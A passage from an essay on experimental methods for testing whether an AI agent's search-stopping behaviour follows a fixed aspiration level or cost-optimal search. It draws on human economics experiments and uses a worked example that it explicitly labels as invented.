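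If so, a falling threshold could still be cost-optimal for a person whose hidden cost rises. It could equally be an aspiration level that adapts to disappointment, since a longer wait also disappoints. The experiment is better evidence of what triggers the decline than of which rule produces it.

An AI agent presumably doesn't get bored, but its context grows with every page, which may have a similar effect. To copy the design, we can add several pages of irrelevant text between inspections in one version and none in another. If the agent's stated minimum falls faster with the extra text, context length is at least part of the reason. If it falls equally fast in both, the number of disappointing options is a more likely cause.

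The average stated threshold among those still searching can stay level while every individual's threshold falls, because people with low standards leave early. Students who took their first offer had initially named an average minimum of 5.71, while those who went on to see five or more offers had started at 19.03, though some of this gap arose because the environments differed. The experimenter should therefore track changes within each episode instead of comparing the average minimum at the first inspection with the average at the fifth.

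Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method forces people to act on a threshold even if they wouldn't otherwise use one. In the earlier example with two possible markets, the best policy accepts an 85 but rejects a 120, and an agent that has to name a single minimum can't express that. To find out whether an agent uses a threshold at all, a tester needs episodes in which nobody asks for one.

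### When the question changes the search

Asking for a threshold can also change how people search. Cox and Oaxaca found that committing to a minimum affected how long people searched in the first two of their four conditions, but the effect then wore off.

Bugbee and Gonzalez, in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, found a larger, lasting effect. In each of 50 rounds, their 143 participants opened up to ten boxes in a row, without being able to go back, and earned a bonus only if they chose the box with the highest value. One group chose without naming a minimum acceptable value. A second group named a minimum before each box and had to follow it, and a third named a minimum but could ignore it.

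| Group | Boxes opened on average | Highest box chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No stated minimum | 5.08 | 46% |
| Binding minimum | 3.55 | 38% |
| Non-binding minimum | 3.20 | 34% |

An optimal player would have opened 5.92 boxes. Naming a minimum made people stop much too early, even when they were free to ignore the number. The effect showed no sign of fading over the 50 rounds.

The stated minimums didn't change significantly from the first box to the last, although the optimal ones fall as the boxes run out. The group that never stated a minimum searched longer and did better than the two groups that did, so stated minimums are a poor guide to how people behave when nobody asks for one, and their stability doesn't show that people normally apply a fixed standard.

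Bugbee and Gonzalez also report that participants with a non-binding minimum followed it for only 20.7 percent of boxes, but this figure seems unreliable. A rough calculation from the other rates they report suggests that people who ignored their minimum would have matched it about 45 percent of the time. Their simulated learner matched its own threshold only 25.6 percent of the time, even though that threshold was the value at which it rated taking a box and passing equally. Such a program should mostly follow its threshold, so the way matches were counted may partly explain the low rates.

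### Choosing an aspiration level openly

In *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017), participants named aspiration levels as part of the task. Each of the 48 participants faced 100 problems. Every problem had several hidden payoffs between 1 and 100, and participants could not tell how likely each value was. They could take the lowest payoff at no cost, pay a fee K to get the highest, or pay a smaller fee k to ask whether any payoff reached a level they chose. They could ask repeatedly, and when they stopped, they received the lowest payoff that met the highest level known to be attainable.

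The experiment tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people try to keep their worst possible regret small. The theory recommends an aspiration level halfway between the lowest and highest values still possible, so that each answer halves the range. The number of questions, M, is the largest whole number for which halving is still worthwhile:

M = int[log₂((U − L)/k)]

U and L are the starting upper and lower bounds. With L = 1 and U = 100, a person should plan on at most six questions if each costs 1 point, and at most three if each costs 10. The first aspiration level is 50.5 in both cases.

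So under this theory, the cost affects how many times people ask but not the level they ask about. An experimenter who recorded only the first level would see the same number at both costs and might mistake a plan that accounts for cost for a fixed standard. Asking the agent how many more inspections it expects to make would help avoid this mistake.

Participants chose levels close to the midpoint of the range still possible, though they gave the upper bound slightly more weight than the lower one. Their levels changed with that range, unlike a fixed standard. The theory was worse at predicting when people would set a level at all, and only 56.1 percent of the 4,800 choices between the three strategies agreed with it. Participants took the free payoff half the time, though the theory recommended this in 17.5 percent of problems, and they usually asked fewer questions than it recommended.

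They earned 31.8 units on average, compared with 24.3 for someone following the theory, so they may have been trying to maximize average earnings instead of limiting regret. Hey and colleagues also raise this possibility. A searcher that fails to match one definition of optimal behaviour may be pursuing a different goal quite well.

### Asking a language model

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with the decisions they make in specific situations. A threshold that a model names when asked is a stated preference, so it is worth checking against the options the model accepts.

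In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models made medical decisions in which they could give a diagnosis or defer. When the researchers asked the models how they weighed different errors against each other, their answers often didn't match the weights implied by their decisions.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in stopping decisions. In copies of the conversation, they asked agents to estimate their chance of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points on failing sources, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points.

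In another condition, the harness showed the three smaller models how many useless results they had received in a row, then prompted them to compare their chances and choose whether to continue or answer. They didn't become more likely to stop as the count rose. These are small models, and stronger ones may connect their estimates to their actions more reliably, but an experimenter shouldn't assume they do.

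The supplier task probably works best in three versions. In the first, nobody mentions thresholds. In the second, the experimenter asks for the agent's minimum in a copy of the conversation, so the question can't affect the search, but the agent has no reason to answer carefully. In the third, the agent names a binding minimum before each inspection. Cox and Oaxaca's students always made their binding choices second, after some practice, but a language model can start each version with no practice from the others.

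The wording of the question can also suggest a stopping rule to the agent. "What score would be good enough?" suggests a fixed standard, while "At what score is another look no longer worth 2 points?" practically states the cost-optimal rule. A plainer question is "What is the lowest score you would accept from the next supplier?" Even this may prompt a model to calculate the answer, 80, so a correct reply doesn't show that it would have done the calculation unasked.

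The planted options from earlier can test whether the agent uses the threshold it names. Suppose it names 80 when inspections cost 2 points and 60 when they cost 8, but passes over a planted 70 at both costs in the version without questions. It can set a cost-optimal threshold when asked, but doesn't use it in an ordinary search. If the agent instead names 80 at both costs and passes over the 70 at both, its answers match its choices, and a fixed aspiration level becomes much more plausible.

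## Estimating the threshold and classifying the agent

An agent may not use the threshold it states, so the experimenter also needs to estimate one from the options the agent accepts and rejects. The estimate has to allow for inconsistent choices, because an agent that usually rejects an option with a value of 78 may sometimes accept one. An experiment with people shows how to make such an estimate.

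### Searching through sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin asked students at New York University to choose among amounts of money written out as sums, such as "nine minus four plus two". The task had six versions, with 10, 20 or 40 options and either three or seven operations in each sum. The experimenters knew which option was best, but students had to do arithmetic to find out. Most options were worth little and a few were worth a lot, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. Students saw a graph of this distribution beforehand, so they had nothing to learn about it while searching.

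In the main experiment, 76 students could select any option at any time and change their selection as often as they liked. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid whatever the student had selected at that moment. This gave students a reason to always select the best option they had found so far, and their clicks recorded how their provisional choice changed. Caplin and Dean (2010) point out in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that final choices alone would not have been enough to estimate a threshold.

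If students worked out one sum at a time and kept the better option, each new selection should have been worth at least as much as the one before. Caplin, Dean and Martin measured how closely students fit this pattern with a consistency index, the largest share of a student's selections that never falls in value. A student who selects $5, $9, $7 and $12 scores 0.75, because dropping either the $9 or the $7 leaves three selections that rise in value. Almost 70 percent of students scored above 0.9.

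Random clicking also produces some rising sequences, so the researchers compared each student's score with the scores of 1,000 random clickers simulated for that student. Of the 76 students, 68 scored above the 95th percentile of their simulated scores, and the threshold estimates use these 68.

### Estimating a threshold from noisy decisions

The estimate assumes that a student who has just selected an option worth v stops if v is at least T + ε. T is a threshold shared by everyone in that version of the task, and ε is a random error, drawn afresh for each decision from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1. The probability of stopping is then

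P(stop) = Φ(v − T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. A student holding an option worth exactly T stops half the time, and one holding an option worth a dollar more stops 84 percent of the time. The estimated threshold is the T that makes the students' actual decisions most probable.

A selection that the student later replaced counted as a decision to continue. A final selection counted as a decision to stop only if the student submitted it before time ran out and the set contained a better option. Without a better option in the set, a student might keep looking and find nothing to switch to, which looks the same as stopping.

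| Options in the set | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86 percent of decisions with short sums and 78 percent with long ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They fitted some individuals very badly, but leaving out the six worst cases hardly changed the estimates.

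Two other explanations fit the students' choices less well. One is that students searched for a fixed time, but they stopped quickly when the first option they found was good. The other is that they looked at every option and made arithmetic mistakes. To explain the choices among 40 short sums this way, the typical error had to be about $3.50, nearly as much as the average option was worth. Even then, the model predicted that students would miss the best option in 25 percent of rounds, and they missed it in 38 percent.

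### The effects of complexity and set size

Long sums take more effort, so a cost-optimal searcher should have a lower threshold for them. The estimated threshold was lower for long sums at every set size.

The threshold for short sums rose from $9.54 to $15.54 as the set grew, even though set size should have made no difference because students could go back to earlier options. Healy (2026) notes in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* that theory predicts the effect of complexity but not that of set size. Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where people don't know what is available and looking further in a large set helps them find out.

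The paper calls these students' behavior satisficing, but it uses the word for any search that ends at a threshold, even one that changes with the task. A strict first-acceptable stopper would have had the same threshold in all six versions. The students evidently weren't searching that way, and their search wasn't quite cost-optimal either.

### A threshold that should have fallen

The random payment moment also allowed a sharper test. As a round goes on, the payment moment has more likely passed already, and further searching is less likely to affect what the student earns. Caplin, Dean and Martin show that the optimal threshold R(t) then satisfies

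E[max(x − R(t), 0)] = κ / (q × J(t))

Here κ is the effort cost of searching for one period, q is the chance that one period is enough to work out an option, and J(t) is the probability that searching from time t onwards still affects the payment. In a second experiment, only the final choice counted, so J(t) was always 1 and the best threshold was constant. In the main experiment, J(t) fell towards zero, and the best threshold fell with it. In the running example, halving J has the same effect as doubling the cost from 2 to 4 points, which lowers the threshold from 80 to about 72.

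The researchers tested this by comparing pairs of decisions. If a student's threshold is fixed, every option the student stopped at should be worth more than every option the student held while searching on. If the threshold falls over time, this has to be true only for pairs in which the stop came earlier in its round than the decision to continue did in its own. A falling threshold therefore implies fewer predictions, and if students' thresholds had fallen, those predictions should have been wrong less often. Instead, they were wrong in 32 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for a fixed threshold.

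This is good evidence that thresholds didn't fall much, but the comparison is probably slightly biased against detecting a fall. If a student is pickier in some rounds, those rounds last longer, so late decisions come mostly from picky rounds. The student would then often reject good options late, even if the threshold fell somewhat within every round.

Theory also predicts a lower threshold overall when the payment moment is random than when only the final choice counts. The estimates were lower in four of the six versions, although the paper's text reverses this comparison. Students may therefore have adjusted their overall threshold to the incentives without lowering it as the round went on. Caplin, Dean and Martin conclude that people may satisfice because, as Simon argued, it is a rule of thumb that works well enough in many situations.

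We can give an AI agent the same test. The agent keeps one option selected throughout the episode. Afterward, the harness draws a step number from 1 to 20 and awards the value of the option selected at that step, minus 2 points per inspection. The optimal threshold, given this penalty, starts near 80, falls to about 72 by the eleventh inspection and reaches 60 by the sixteenth. Few searches last that long with random options, so the experimenter should make the early options poor and place one worth 70 near the end.

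### Classifying an agent

An agent's log is better data than the students' clicks, because it shows every inspection, including those that didn't lead to a new selection. Each inspection gives one decision to stop or continue, and for each condition the experimenter can fit the curve

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(y − T)))

where y is the best value so far, T is the value at which the agent is equally likely to stop or continue, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes around T. Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, used a curve of this kind for people buying airline tickets.

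Caplin, Dean and Martin fixed the amount of noise in advance, but it is better to estimate β when testing an agent. If β is close to zero, the quality of the best option hardly affects when the agent stops, and T doesn't mean much. At the other extreme, an agent may reject everything up to 78 and accept everything from 81. The curve has no best-fitting slope in that case, and the experimenter should report that the threshold lies between 78 and 81.

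The next step is to fit each rival rule to all conditions at once. Under a fixed aspiration level, T is the same in every condition. Under cost-optimal search, T equals the reservation value, and there may be one hidden cost to estimate. Under a relative standard, T is at the same relative position in every range, such as the bottom of the top fifth. For agents with a fixed sample size or a deadline, the number of inspections replaces y.

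Another rule worth including is to stop once the payoff, after subtracting search costs, reaches a set level. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks* (Schunk and Winter, 2007) describes an experiment in which students at the University of Mannheim shopped for an object worth €500 to them and paid €1 for each price they saw. Schunk and Winter compared each student's decisions with 116 candidate rules and chose the rule that predicted the most decisions. For 37 percent of students, no rule did better than stopping at a set payoff after search costs.

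Schunk and Winter call these students satisficers, but such an agent isn't a first-acceptable stopper in our sense. Suppose it stops once its score minus its total inspection costs reaches 70. In the running example, where each inspection costs 2 points, it needs a 72 at the first inspection and a 74 at the second, so its threshold rises as it searches. If each inspection costs 8 points, it needs a 78, then an 86, then a 94. A higher inspection cost therefore raises this agent's threshold but lowers a cost-optimal agent's.

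Their analysis also shows that searchers are hard to classify from one set of conditions. For 47 percent of students, they couldn't distinguish between two optimal rules that treat money already spent differently. Any constant threshold was also optimal for someone with the right attitude to risk, so they used lotteries to measure each student's risk attitude separately. Risk attitude did not explain how the students searched, but a dislike of losses did. An experimenter can offer an agent similar lotteries in a separate conversation.

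A model with a separate threshold for each decision provides a benchmark for how well any threshold rule could do. Baumann and colleagues fitted such a model to the choices of 129 people, who searched through up to ten ticket prices in each of 200 rounds without being able to go back. The model had 10 parameters, including a threshold for each of the nine positions where people had a choice. A model whose thresholds lay on a straight line predicted almost as well with 3 parameters. A third model, which allowed systematic deviations from the optimal thresholds, showed significant misfit for 35 percent of participants, compared with 8 percent for the first model.

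For an agent, the flexible model has a separate threshold, T, in each condition. If cost-optimal search predicts the agent's stopping decisions as well as this model does, the threshold has changed across conditions in the way that rule requires. If every rule predicts much worse than the flexible model, the agent shouldn't be classified by the rule that happens to fit best.

These comparisons should use episodes that were not used for fitting, because a rule with more parameters can always fit the original data better. Holding out a whole condition is a stronger test. The experimenter could fit the rules at costs of 0.5, 2 and 8 and predict behaviour at 4.5, where the reservation value is 70. The best score for a rule is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the agent did. Counting correct predictions is cruder, since thresholds of 60 and 80 give the same prediction for every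 option outside that range.

When no single rule predicts well, the agent may be switching between them. The experimenter can then fit a mixture:

P(episode) = w × P(episode under cost-optimal search) + (1 − w) × P(episode under a fixed level)

and report w, the share of episodes that follow cost-optimal search. A mixture can look like a compromise. At a cost of 8, an agent that uses a threshold of 60 in half its episodes and 80 in the rest takes a planted 70 half the time. So does an agent with one noisy threshold at 70. Planting a 62 and a 78 in different episodes distinguishes them, because the switching agent takes each about half the time, while the other agent usually rejects the 62 and takes the 78.

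### How many episodes to run

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for sample size. For two conditions with separate episodes, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

where n is the number of episodes in each condition, d is the difference between the averages, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances. The two constants limit false alarms to 5 percent and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 percent power.

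A cost-optimal agent averages 5 inspections at a cost of 2 and 2.5 at a cost of 8. The variances in search length are 20 and 3.75, so the formula gives 7.84 × 23.75 / 6.25, or about 30 episodes per condition. Miller recommends comparing results on the same items wherever possible. If the agent sees the same sequences of options at both costs, about 21 episodes per condition are enough. An agent that responds only half as much, with a threshold that falls from 80 to 70, needs about 79 episodes per condition when the two costs use different sequences.

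A test with a planted option needs far fewer episodes. Suppose the agent takes a planted option worth 70 in 10 percent of episodes when inspections cost 2 points and in 90 percent when they cost 8. By my calculation, seven episodes per condition then give a standard exact test more than 80 percent power. If the agent always takes the option at the higher cost and never at the lower one, four episodes per condition are enough for a significant result.

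### Why thirty runs are not thirty subjects

These numbers assume that the episodes are independent. If the experimenter runs one prompt 30 times with the same sequence of options, a nearly deterministic agent will do the same thing each time, and the experimenter will learn only how it handles that sequence. Each episode in a condition therefore needs its own sequence.

Every episode comes from the same model. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from the model's possible outputs, but they are not independent in the way different people's answers are. Treating them as separate participants makes the results look more precise than they are. Thirty episodes can show fairly well how an agent behaves under one wording, but its behaviour might change if the prompt used "report" instead of "data sheet". Lin cites research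 in which trivial changes to a prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The remedy is to write several versions of the prompt and analyse the episodes from each as a group. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise recommends planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of runs.

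The correction can be large. If each group contains m episodes and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then N episodes give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Sixty episodes spread evenly over ten wordings, with a correlation of 0.3, are equivalent to 24 independent episodes. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses a mixed-effects model to estimate separately how much variation comes from the wording, the language model and chance.

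Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, unless one wants to study the model at that lower temperature. An agent that accepts a 75 in 40 percent of episodes at its usual setting might never accept one at a temperature of zero.

### An invented agent

The following agent and its results are invented. We test it at two costs, 2 and 8 points, and on two ranges of values, 0–100 and 50–150. Each of the four conditions has 20 episodes, spread over four wordings of the prompt. The first three options are worth about 34, 41 and 70 on the lower range, and about 84, 91 and 120 on the higher range.

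The prompt also explains that the harness chose the cost at random, independently of the suppliers' scores. Otherwise the agent might assume that expensive data sheets belong to better suppliers. Lin describes an experiment in which a model was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and inferred that competitors' prices had changed too, so its chance of buying initially rose with the price. Telling the model about the experimental design restored a plausible pattern.

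| Cost | Range | Cost-optimal threshold | Top-fifth threshold | Invented agent's threshold | Planted options taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–100 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 2 of 20 |
| 8 | 0–100 | 60 | 80 | 78 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 | 50–150 | 130 | 130 | 129 | 2 of 20 |
| 8 | 50–150 | 110 | 130 | 127 | 4 of 20 |

The agent's threshold rose by about 50 when the values did, as cost-optimal search predicts. An agent with a fixed threshold of 80 would have accepted the 84 on the higher range, but this agent rejected it.

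The cost made little difference. The agent took 4 of 40 planted options at the lower cost and 7 of 40 at the higher one, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about −7.5 to 22.5). A cost-optimal agent with the same amount of noise would have taken about 36 of 40 at the higher cost, a difference of 80 points. Allowing for the four wordings would widen the interval, but it is unlikely to reach 80 points.

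We can also use the low-cost episodes to predict the agent's choices in the others. At a cost of 2, the agent took an option 10 points below its threshold in 10 percent of cases. At a cost of 8, it should again take 10 percent of the planted options if it uses a top-fifth standard, but 90 percent if it searches cost-optimally. The agent's actual decisions had a geometric mean probability of 61 percent under the top-fifth rule and 15 percent under cost-optimal search (the geometric mean corresponds to the logarithmic score).

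The agent may be using a relative standard, the top-fifth rule, or it may be calculating reservation values correctly but always assuming a cost of 2, perhaps because it missed that the cost had changed. Both would produce thresholds of 80, 80, 130 and 130. To tell them apart, we widen the range to 0–400 and keep the cost at 2. An agent that calculates should then reject a planted 340, but our invented agent accepts it in 17 of 20 episodes, so the relative standard is the better explanation.

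Finally, we offer the agent two tools that differ only in price, and it almost always chooses the cheaper one. So the price of an inspection affects which tool the agent chooses, but not when it stops. The agent therefore neither stops at the first acceptable option nor searches until the cost outweighs the gain.

### Other mixed results

If an agent's threshold instead falls from 80 to 60 on both ranges when the cost rises, the agent is responding to the cost but not to what it could gain by searching further. It may be treating a high cost as a hint to keep the search short, or it may have learned thresholds that suit values up to 100 and never adjusted them.

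The threshold may also move with the range, but by a smaller amount. If all values rise by 50 and the threshold rises by only 30, a constant hidden cost can't explain the shortfall, because the reservation value rises by the full 50 whatever the hidden cost is. The agent may doubt the stated range, or it may still be relying partly on its old standard. Asking the agent what it expects the next option to be worth helps distinguish between these explanations.

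Some changes make an agent stop sooner without making it more selective about when it stops. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents permission to answer without evidence, the agents stopped indiscriminately. In a search task, indiscriminate stopping would produce a flatter curve (a lower β), and an experimenter who compared only thresholds could mistake it for a response to cost.

If the agent can return to earlier options, I would also vary the total number of options, which shouldn't affect its threshold under either rule. If the threshold rises when the list grows from 10 suppliers to 40, as the students' thresholds did, neither rule fully describes the agent.

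### When an aspiration level adjusts completely

If an agent's aspiration level equals the reservation value at every cost and for every quality distribution, the agent stops at the same option as a cost-optimal searcher in every episode, just as the two agents with a threshold of 80 did under constant conditions. Varying the conditions helped only because an ordinary aspiration level fails to adjust to changes in cost, quality distribution or both. If the aspiration level always matches the reservation value, further episodes can't distinguish the two descriptions.

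An experiment can still test how quickly the agent adjusts. An agent whose acceptance level adapts through experience needs some episodes to catch up after a change, while one that works out the gain and the cost can respond immediately. The experimenter could use an unusual range, such as 310 to 360 with a cost of 4, for which the reservation value is 340. If the agent rejects a 335 and accepts a 345 in a new conversation without practice, it didn't learn that level during the experiment. It probably didn't memorize the level in training either, though it may have learned a general formula there.

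An agent with such a formula could set its aspiration level once, before the search, and take the first option that meets it. Another agent could compare the expected gain with the cost after every inspection. With a known distribution and a constant cost, the two would always behave the same way, so telling them apart would require evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions.
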